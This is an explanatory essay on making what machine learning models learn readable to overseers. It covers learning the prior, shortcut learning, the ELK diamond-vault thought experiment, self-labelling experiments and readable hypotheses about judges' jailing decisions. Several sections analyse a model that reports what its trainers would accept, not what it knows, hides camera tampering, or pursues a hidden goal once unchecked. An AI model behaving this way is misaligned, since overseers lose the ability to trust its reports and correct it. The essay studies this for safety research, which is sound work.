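# Human-readable hypotheses for explaining what machine learning systems learn beyond human knowledge

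## Background: labels, prior beliefs and readable hypotheses

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. With enough examples, it can pick up regularities that no person has noticed. This is much of the reason for building one, but it also means that the overseer, the person or group who must judge the system's answers or plans, may not know enough to tell which are good and which only look good.

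One proposed remedy is to express what can be learned from the examples as a readable hypothesis, a statement that people can evaluate themselves and then apply to new cases. Paul Christiano proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in 2020 and called it "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, restated it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Understanding either name requires some vocabulary from statistics.

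### Labels and distribution shift

A labelled case is an input together with its right answer, such as a photograph of a dog and the name of its breed. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To fit the model to labelled cases, a training program feeds an input through the formula, compares the output with the label, and computes a penalty that grows with the mismatch. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. After many such changes, the formula gives the right answer on nearly all the labelled cases, even though nobody has told the program what a dog is.

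To check whether a model has learned something general or has just memorised the answers, developers set aside a random sample of the labelled cases before training and score the model on them afterwards. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a high score as a guarantee about average performance on future cases from the same source as the training data. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when future cases differ systematically from the training cases.

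One example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining the answers of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). The researchers fitted a classifier to posts from internet discussion groups on Christianity and on atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects (819 of each), where guessing would score about 50%. The posts contained headers and author names that gave away the group, which the web pages lacked. When the researchers removed many of these giveaways by hand and refitted the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the held-back posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two versions by their scores on held-back posts would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

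We write D for the labelled set and D* for the unlabelled set, which contains the cases that matter but whose right answers nobody has. In the web page experiment, the researchers could see the damage because they had labels for the new pages too. A true D* has no labels from which to compute a score.

### Several rules for the same photographs

Barnes illustrates the problem with an example about dogs. People who are familiar with dogs but don't know all the breeds have to label photographs by breed without a guidebook. They have a labelled set D in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In D*, some of the huskies stand on grass. One rule that fits D is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks a lot like a wolf. Another is that a photograph shows a husky if many of the pixels in its bottom half are white. No penalty computed on D can separate these rules, because they give the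 same labels for every photograph in D, though they give different labels for every husky on grass in D*.

Those are only the rules that are easy to put into words. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use a toy problem small enough to count the rules exactly. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven binary digits, and each gets a yes or a no. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 of them, there are 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) ways to fill in the other 64, and each gives a rule that fits the data perfectly. A learner that picks one of these rules at random does no better than chance on the 64 inputs it has not seen.

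So to work, a learning method must favour some rules over others before the data arrive. These built-in preferences are its inductive bias. They come from the shape of the formula, the starting values of the parameters and the procedure that adjusts them, and mostly nobody chose them specifically for dogs. Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, are strongly biased towards simple rules. A rule is simple, roughly, if a short description is enough to reproduce all its answers. When the researchers weakened this bias by widening the spread of the random starting values, the networks did much worse when the rule to be learned was simple. When it was very complex, they did poorly with either spread.

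The wrong rule is often simpler than the right one, so a preference for simple rules, which people share with learning systems, can mislead. Checking for white at the bottom of a picture is far simpler than recognising a wolf-like animal in any pose on any background. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the point more formally. A short rule that fits the training data comes with a good guarantee of average performance on cases from the same source, but outside that domain, the same preference for short rules can pick one that only happened to agree with the right rule in training. In one of the paper's examples, a rule that checks whether two points in a network are connected matches every training case but fails on connected networks of other kinds.

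Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as using a rule that predicts well in training but is unstable when the data distribution shifts, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) counts it among the most chronic problems of deep learning. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a bias against simple solutions when the problem is hard. Vision took millions of years to evolve, so a trivial rule that seems to solve it probably relies on something superficial.

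What a model learns also depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in medical photographs, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and by more than the smaller number of photographs would easily explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives an example of how such differences can affect a person, in which one model denies a loan that another, equally accurate model would approve.

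In the husky example, the sensible rule fits D as well as the shortcut does, so we only need a way to break the tie. In other cases the shortcut can fit better. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink, because doctors had drawn surgical markings around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the picture. If so, the rule that best fits D has to use the ink, and a rule that still works on unmarked skin will fit D less well.

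### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Statisticians have a standard way of writing down preferences that come before the data. The prior of a hypothesis is how probable one takes it to be before seeing the data. The likelihood is how probable those data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a hypothesis Z and a labelled set D:

P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × P(Z) / P(D)

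The left side is the probability of Z given the data. On the right, P(D | Z) is the likelihood and P(Z) is the prior. P(D), the overall probability of the data, is the same for every hypothesis, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

If every hypothesis fits D perfectly, as in the count of 2^64 rules, then each has a likelihood of 1 and their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Someone who found the white-pixel rule a thousand times less plausible than the wolf-like dog hypothesis before looking at D should still find it a thousand times less plausible afterwards, even if D included another million photographs of huskies on snow.

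A neural network has no prior beliefs, but its inductive bias plays the same role. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition of Christiano's scheme, treats inductive bias and a prior as essentially equivalent. Mingard and colleagues define the prior of a rule as the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. In their toy problem, Bayes' rule with this prior predicted the main features of what trained networks learned, which is decent evidence that inductive bias does act as a prior. They could not repeat the full calculation on larger networks because of their size.

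Barnes argues that a network's prior, unlike a person's, probably does not favour the wolf-like dog over the white pixels. The human prior is how plausible a person finds a hypothesis before seeing how well it fits the data. The labellers in the example have never learned the husky breed, but knowing that breed names refer to animals, and not to the ground under them, is enough for their prior to favour the dog.

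In learning the prior, people also supply the likelihood. A labeller assumes that Z is true, looks at a photograph, and estimates the probability of the observed label. The scheme then searches for the Z with the highest sum of human log prior and log likelihood on D. People have a lot of experience to draw on when they judge hypotheses about dogs, but it is far less clear whether their judgement is as reliable on a subject that nobody understands.

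### Three meanings of "beyond human knowledge"

A model fitted to a great deal of protein data might contain regularities about folding that no biologist has stated. Barnes gives protein folding as an example of a domain where it is unclear how to help a person follow the instructions. Nobody knows whether a hypothesis about such unstated regularities is correct, so people have to judge it by its plausibility, its fit to the cases that do have labels, and new experiments where those are possible.

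Sometimes other people know what the overseer doesn't. The husky example is such a case, and Barnes concedes that this makes it unexciting, because in practice one would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. Such cases are still convenient for research. An experimenter can withhold the guide, try to recover its contents from labelled photographs, and then compare the result with the guide. But success on a subject with a guide may not carry over to subjects without one, because the fact that somebody has already described the breeds in words suggests that they were not so hard to describe.

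People sometimes have a skill they cannot explain. Barnes thinks explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples, and labellers who look for features they can name may do worse than those who rely on unconscious pattern recognition. Such tacit knowledge is still useful for oversight, because a person can look at an answer and see that it is wrong. But a written hypothesis may leave out what made the person good at the task.

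One model can easily contain all of these at once, and its answers do not come with a note of which is which.

### What makes a hypothesis readable

A readable hypothesis Z is a statement of what there is to learn from the data. A person must be able to judge how plausible it is, apply it to a new case without the model, and find out if it is false.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that to apply Bayes' rule, people have to supply a prior for Z and predictions that assume Z is true, so they must be able to judge how plausible Z is and use it to make predictions. It must also be possible to find Z false, because a statement compatible with every observation would give no guidance about D*. D'Amour and colleagues similarly want developers to write down the behaviour they expect from a model as a "contract" that specially designed test inputs could show to be broken.

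The statement that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog is a readable hypothesis. People can consider it, sort photographs by it, and discover that some large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs are malamutes. The white-pixel rule is also readable, since anyone can apply it and one husky on grass refutes it. A readable hypothesis can be silly, but because it is readable, people can see that before they rely on it.

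Z can also be longer than a sentence. *Notes on Learning the Prior* relays Christiano's example of a few pages of background for a forecaster, with explicit models for extending trends, some assumptions, and guesses at various quantities.

An explanation of a single answer differs from a hypothesis, although people can build a hypothesis from such explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes an earlier experiment with huskies and snow, in which the wolves had the snow behind them. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it labelled animals on snow as wolves. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the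 students saw which parts of each picture had driven the answer, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. This is a large change, though in a small group. Each explanation covered only one picture, so the students had to work out for themselves the general hypothesis that the classifier relies on snow, which they needed to predict its answer for the next picture.

The reasoning steps a language model writes before an answer likewise concern one question. A person can judge whether the steps are plausible and may catch a false one, but needs new steps from the model for the next question. The written steps also need not match the computation that produced the answer, whereas in learning the prior, a hypothesis scores well only if people who use it get the labelled cases right.

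Some labels describe single internal features. Barnes imagines labeling neuron 327, one small computing unit in a network, as an indicator of dog ears. Someone could find that label false by running pictures of ears through the network. But the label alone doesn't explain what a husky is, and nobody can use it without running the network. Barnes also considers letting Z be an entire network with such labels, which makes the text much shorter but dependent on the model. A blind person with purely written instructions would have to work through a photograph pixel by pixel, but could reason about the dog using parts of a network that reliably detect ears, tails and fluffy coats. This approach works well only if the labels are right, and labeling the snow detector a husky detector would do just as well on D as the correct label.

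### Hypotheses about the world and about the model

A hypothesis can be about the world or about the model, and its wording often doesn't make clear which. "Animals on snow are wolves" correctly describes the classifier that the 27 students examined, but it is false as a claim about wolves. "Huskies look like wolves" is true of huskies, but it is a false account of any classifier that relies on snow. We can test a hypothesis about the world by looking at more dogs, whereas testing one about the model involves changing the background of a picture and checking whether the model's answer changes.

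Learning the prior, in its text form, searches for hypotheses about the world. Z is good if it is true of the cases in D and D*, whether or not any network computes anything like it. People who study a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, look for hypotheses about the model. They call a description faithful if it matches what the model computes, rather than just sounding right.

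A model can give accurate answers without using the true explanation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the importance of input features conflicted between models with identical predictions. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are, varying only the random starting point. All the versions tracked human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But when the researchers compared each version's associations between occupations and gender with the actual share of women in those occupations in the United States, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A sentence such as "this model leans on gender when it compares occupations" would therefore describe some versions well and others poorly, although the American labour market was the same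 for all of them.

The kind of hypothesis an overseer needs depends on who will answer the cases in D*. If people will answer them, they need a hypothesis about the world, and its source doesn't matter. If the model will answer them, the overseer needs a hypothesis about the model, because even an excellent description of huskies won't help detect a classifier that relies on snow in the background.

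## Why oversight fails when a model knows more than its overseer

Nobody can score a model's answers on D*, so the overseer has to decide whether to believe them. Paul Christiano has argued that even a perfect record on D can be poor evidence for these answers, because a model can achieve it by giving the answers that people would accept, whether or not they are true.

In this argument, a model knows something if it holds the information and uses it to make predictions, whether or not it is conscious. For example, a program that predicts Alice's next words very well probably represents something about her thoughts, because her thoughts influence what she says. Anyone can check the program's predictions by waiting for Alice to speak, but that wouldn't verify a description of her thoughts. A program fitted only to her words is also unlikely to produce such a description.

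### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model that has learned to answer checkable questions also answers a related question correctly. For example, a model that learned to predict tomorrow might also be able to predict next month. He calls all other information inaccessible. The second kind of accessible information is of limited use to an overseer, because someone without labels can't tell whether the model's skill has carried over to the new question.

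People can often check only a sign of what they care about. They read a bank statement when they want to know how much money they really have, or wait to see whether a machine breaks when they want to know whether it has hidden damage now. Christiano compares relying on checkable signs alone to running a company entirely by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on an easily measured number. Such a company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, including its software quality and its customers' goodwill.

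*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its inhabitants train a model on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and the model then accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check every prediction by observing the planets. But if the model also produced an explanation of the motion, they couldn't tell from the accuracy of its predictions alone whether those predictions were based on that explanation.

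### Two policies with the same score

A policy here is a rule for answering questions. Christiano's argument compares two of them:

1. Training can only reward answers that somebody can score.
2. On those answers, a model that reports what it knows scores the same as one that predicts what its trainers would accept.
3. Predicting what the trainers would accept may be the simpler policy to learn.
4. The policies give different answers where the truth differs from what people would accept, and those are cases that people can't check.

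Penalising implausible or inconsistent answers to the uncheckable questions may not solve the problem, because the trainers have to compute the penalty from something they can see. A model that knows enough about the trainers can predict the penalty and give whichever answer keeps it lowest. Extra checks can even favour this policy over answering truthfully, because the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to people. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight and it tells him that all problems are the fault of his outgroup.

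### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns the argument into a thought experiment. An AI system operates the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

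Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let a thief swap it for a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. All of them produce the same video, in which the diamond appears safe. But the predictor must have represented the swap or the tampering to predict that video correctly, so it contains the information the overseer needs.

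The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenes in which a weak AI operates the machinery and people can see exactly what happened. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that such a reporter would also answer honestly in complicated scenes, but they then describe two reporters that this training could produce.

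In this example, the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables in which the probabilities of each depend on certain others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and reports which of the person's values matches its position. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every scene that people understand, but if the camera shows a fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is there.

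A real network won't be a tidy Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method should work in such a simple case, and that a messier predictor would probably make honest reporting harder to train.

### Better labels move the boundary

Labels for harder scenes would only partly fix this. To get them, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three others will miss the attack, so a reporter that imitates this observer would be penalized. A reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for all hundred, would avoid the penalty but still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

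AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, and people could then label those scenes too. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and competent. They worry about the computation required, because fitting a network to data may pick up regularities with much less computation than discovering and explaining them as scientists do. They suggest that a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. Developers without enough computation to get the explanation would be left with a reporter that imitates the best-informed observer they could produce.

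Learning the prior is meant to close this gap by searching directly for the hypothesis that lets people predict best. One objection is that this hypothesis might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say where the diamond is.

Each of these repairs would let people label more cases, which could prevent a lot of harm in practice. But the overseer could not use them to determine which reporter the training had produced, as long as even the best-informed person would still misjudge some scenes.

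### Is telling people what they would accept simpler?

If the simulator and the translator fit D equally well, the learner's prior determines which one it learns, as it did with the husky rules. Suppose a learner halves a policy's prior for every extra binary digit in its shortest description. If the simulator's description is 20 digits shorter, the simulator starts out about a million times more probable than the translator, and adding more error-free labels doesn't change that ratio.

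Human mistakes make this worse, because the simulator copies the person labelling the data and so predicts their mistaken labels. If the translator gives each mistaken label a probability of 1%, then ten mistakes that the simulator predicts with near certainty multiply the simulator's advantage over the translator by about 10^20. Careless labelling is therefore dangerous even when nearly all the labels are right.

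Whether the simulator has a shorter description than the translator depends on the model. The translator has to convert the model's variables into terms that people use, which could take a long description if those variables are very different from human concepts. The simulator needs an account of how people reach their conclusions. A language model has already learned a great deal about this from human writing, so its simulator may need little more than a switch from reporting what is true to reporting what people would believe. A model trained only on protein structures has no such account to draw on, so its simulator could easily be longer than its translator.

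Another argument for honesty is that a learner that favours less computation might favour the honest policy, because a model that works out what is true and then what to say about it does more computation than one that simply reports the truth. But the human simulator can skip working out what is true if the video alone is enough to predict what people would think. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases in which the human simulator is both much simpler and much faster than the direct translator.

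The same document describes a plausible fix that fails to rule out such a simulator. Because the simulator uses only what is visible, one could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a simulator can satisfy this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the internal state without reporting what that state represents.

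Christiano's other argument concerns the prior itself. Theorists sometimes study a universal prior P, which has the property that for any other computable prior Q there is a positive constant c such that, for all data x,

P(x) > c × Q(x)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into a statement about penalties:

−log P(x) < −log Q(x) + log(1/c)

A learner that uses P thus does worse than one that uses Q by at most log(1/c), however much data there is. This difference is negligible with enough data, but when D is small it may be larger than anything that could be learned from D, so a bad universal prior can lead to bad conclusions for a long time.

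A learner with a bad prior can shorten this detour by finding a rule that itself contains a better prior and reasons with it. Christiano thinks the simplest rules of this kind would be goal-directed. Their goal might be to predict well, or it might be something else that good predictions serve for now. In the second case, the rule could behave very differently once nobody can check its predictions. He is unsure how serious this problem is in practice. The argument is clearest for idealised learners that search over all programs. The toy experiments of Mingard and colleagues support the claim that neural networks prefer simple rules, but they don't show whether a simulator is simpler than a translator. Christiano would prefer to give the learner a better prior from the start, which is the motivation for learning the prior.

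### What people can check without understanding it

Under the first premise, a model can be trained only on answers that somebody can score, but people can score some answers they don't understand. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecast of rain by going outside. Researchers can run an experiment to test a model's prediction, even if they have no idea why the model made it.

Both kinds of check have limits for oversight. A forecast about the next thirty years can't be checked in time to train a model now, and an experiment can only test conditions that people are able and willing to create. Both also depend on instruments that can mislead, such as the vault's camera.

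Mathematics looks like the best case for checking without understanding. People or models can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then check each step. A reader who can't follow the argument can still run the check. A large test of this approach began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

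About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to follow the argument or take it on trust. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, changing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

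The three withdrawals out of 722 count only the errors that someone had found by the next day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that his concern is with the proofs that have no Lean version, which are slow to read. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty results in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one with a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

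For the formalised results, Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people have to judge for themselves whether the statement means what the accompanying paper or press release claims.

OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the result is fine, but no computer has checked the argument that people would read in the paper to learn why it is true.

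The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about which statement was proved. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another well-known prize problem. After the release of the Lean code, a hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the code establishes only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that a series of approximations has some limit, without a proof that the limit has the properties the theory needs. The official problem description excludes this as a solution unless other techniques establish those properties. The charge of fraud in the post goes well beyond the mathematics, but if the post is right about the statement, the announcement would be misleading even if every step of the proof were valid.

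A group of physicists eventually released all 1,147 pages of the Yang–Mills manuscript with their own assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* complains that the assessments of the central material mainly check that the formal version agrees with the claims in words. But an overseer still has to check this, because Lean does not.

In December, IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reported on six new manuscripts, about 465 pages in all, presenting a claimed counterexample to a long-standing conjecture about four-dimensional spheres. The Lean proof covers the core claim that a counterexample exists, but it omits many of the papers' other conclusions and takes a different route from the papers. OpenAI noted that it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files, and no independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the result.

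Experts can also check a model's result by working to understand it. When a model refuted a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and, according to OpenAI, wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. That took a lot of expert work for one theorem, and it would be hard to repeat for the 372 groups of results that arrived in a single day.

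The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Tools can score some answers that no person understands, and developers can train on those scores. But most of what an overseer wants to know has no formal statement. Nobody can state in Lean that a plan will leave people better off, and if a model supplied such a statement, a person would have to understand it well enough to check whether it expressed the intended claim.

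### Models trained on labels they make themselves

Whether training produces human simulators is an empirical question. In 2023, researchers working on weak-to-strong generalisation tried to bring out strong models' abilities with supervision from people or systems weaker than the models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed the supervisor and had language models label D* themselves. These models had learned from text but had no further training as assistants.

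Their method looks for labels that make sense together. For each case, the model estimates the probability of its label given all the other labelled cases. The method gives a complete set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(label of a case | that case and all the other labelled cases) − I

where the sum runs over all cases, I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. It is a contradiction, for instance, to label two different answers to the same sum as correct. The contradiction term is there because a model could otherwise make every label predictable by giving all the cases the same one.

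The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It picks a case, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps every change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck early, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the finished labels and scored it on separate test cases with known answers.

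| Task | Accuracy after training on benchmark or human labels | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

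These results are striking for a method that uses no external labels. The researchers were suspicious of them, so one team member replicated the findings with separate code and a different model. They also compared the model's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Models did substantially worse with the random errors, which suggests that the model's own labels fit some concept it already had.

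These results bear on Christiano's argument less directly than they appear to. In the helpfulness task, the test answers are the majority vote of four people, so the test rewards a model for predicting what people would accept. In the maths and misconceptions tasks, a careful person can find the right answer, so a model that simulates careful people would also score well.

On the blog task, however, five people got 60% right on 100 test pairs, while the model got about 80%. It would have done much worse if it had only reproduced their judgement. This is evidence that a model can give correct answers beyond its overseers' ability when nobody has taught it to. This may be partly because the method never shows the model human mistakes. Ordinary training can reward a model for copying such mistakes, which favours the simulator.

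The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because "what people would believe" is also a coherent concept, and it is common in text written by people. Labels based on it could be highly predictable and free of contradictions. The score U has no term that gives true labels a higher score where popular belief and truth differ. The results were good in these four tasks, which the researchers know because they had the answers.

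Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that the method can bring out a concept only if the concept is already salient to the model, meaning here that the model connects it with the task description.

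This limit is a problem when the model knows things its overseer doesn't. The question about the diamond uses ordinary concepts that a language model surely has, so a similar method might get an honest answer. But if the evidence of tampering is in variables that the model has never connected with words such as "diamond" or "gone", the salient concept may be the appearance of a diamond on camera. For regularities that have no name, people wouldn't know what to ask for. The sun poems test only whether a model can guess a preference it has no information about, which is much easier to diagnose than either of these problems.

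In the largest experiment, the researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model fitted to 5,000 comparisons that the base model had labelled. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant and one trained with Anthropic's human labels. Their average scores matched, but the first assistant scored higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code. The method therefore seems practical at that scale, but a reward model can give high scores to false answers. The researchers expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets their instructions as they intended.

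### How much follows from the argument

The secure part of Christiano's argument is that if an honest policy and an agreeable one give identical answers to every question people can check, scores on those questions can't be used to distinguish them, whichever policy is simpler. An overseer who wants to rely on the model for other questions needs another reason to trust it, such as knowledge of its prior or of the computation behind its answers.

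The argument doesn't establish that models will mislead people. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. They reject a method if they can conceive of any case in which it fails, however unlikely. That is a reasonable way to search for a method that will still work on much more capable systems, but it doesn't estimate how often today's methods fail. The blog experiment is a reason to think that today's methods sometimes work.

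Christiano adds that the problem becomes dangerous only if people care about facts they can't access, systems that use such facts have an advantage over those that don't, and some of these systems can use them to pursue goals that conflict with ours. He sees an asymmetry in the last condition. People need access to one particular quantity to direct a system towards human flourishing, whereas a dangerous system needs only some long-term goal that training happened to make available. How much this asymmetry matters depends on how much of models' knowledge people can learn to read.

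## Putting what a model has learned into sentences

Researchers can test how much of a model's knowledge is human-readable by putting some of it into sentences and measuring how well those sentences predict new cases without the model. Studies of judges, cancer patients and online text have each done at least part of this.

### Recovered signal

Recovered signal is the accuracy of the sentences when someone applies them alone, compared with the accuracy of the full model. Guessing already gets some cases right, so we subtract its accuracy from both:

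recovered signal = (accuracy of sentences − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of full model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people given only the sentences answer 70% correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so the sentences recover 20 of the model's 40 points above chance, or half. The people must not see the model's answers, because they might score well by copying them.

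Studies of this kind mostly report accuracy as either AUC or R². The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, and guessing gives 0.

The choice between AUC and R² can greatly change how much of the model's signal the sentences appear to recover. For weak predictors, the AUC's distance from 0.5 grows roughly in proportion to the correlation between predictions and outcomes, while R² grows with the square of that correlation. If the sentences' predictions correlate with the outcomes half as strongly as the model's do, they recover about half of the signal by AUC but only a quarter by R².

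### Faces and jailing decisions

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for other influences on judges' decisions in records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a neural network on 22,696 arrests to predict the judge's decision from the pixels of the defendant's mug shot.

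Ludwig and Mullainathan then tested the network on 9,604 arrests of other people, 23.3% of whom the judges had jailed. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Jailing rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. The network's predictions were too weakly linked to later arrests to explain the judges' decisions, so Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the pattern to judicial error.

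The network's predictions did not explain what it had found in the faces. A common method highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. When the researchers tried it on a model that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, since nearly every part of a face changes with age. Highlighting also leaves out which way a feature would have to change to raise the prediction. They therefore used pairs of artificial faces:

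1. They trained a generator of realistic mug shots. One network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.
2. They took an artificial face and changed it in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it a realistic face. In one pair, the predictions were 13% and 41%.
3. They showed such pairs to paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and then learned the right answer.
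4. They asked the participants to describe the difference in words.
5. They had other people rate real mug shots for the feature described, and checked whether the ratings tracked the network's predictions.

The researchers left the naming to outsiders because they might otherwise have read their own ideas into the faces. They first tried the procedure on age, where they knew what the participants should find. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

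For the jailing decisions, 54 participants began close to chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them described how well-groomed the person was. The researchers then trained another network on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, so that neither could explain its predictions, and used it to make new pairs. This time, about 22% of the comments from 52 participants referred to a heavy or full face. Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced.

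The table below compares the network's predictions with those of a fitted formula that weights features people had named or already knew about.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC | Recovered by AUC | R² | Recovered by R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, from the mug shot | 0.625 | 100% | 0.0331 | 100% |
| Grooming and heavy face | 0.553 | 42% | 0.0061 | 18% |
| Features known from earlier research, such as sex, age, skin tone and apparent trustworthiness | 0.586 | 69% | 0.0162 | 49% |
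| All of these features and people's guesses about the judge | 0.601 | 81% | 0.0218 | 66% |

The two new features therefore recover a minority of the signal by either measure. The last row does much better, partly because it includes information that the network didn't have. A heavy face, for instance, still helped predict the judge's decision when the formula included the network's prediction. Adding that prediction to everything in the last row raises R² from 0.0218 to 0.0387. The increase of 0.0169 is just over half of the network's R², so about half of what the network learned was missing from the named features and from people's guesses.

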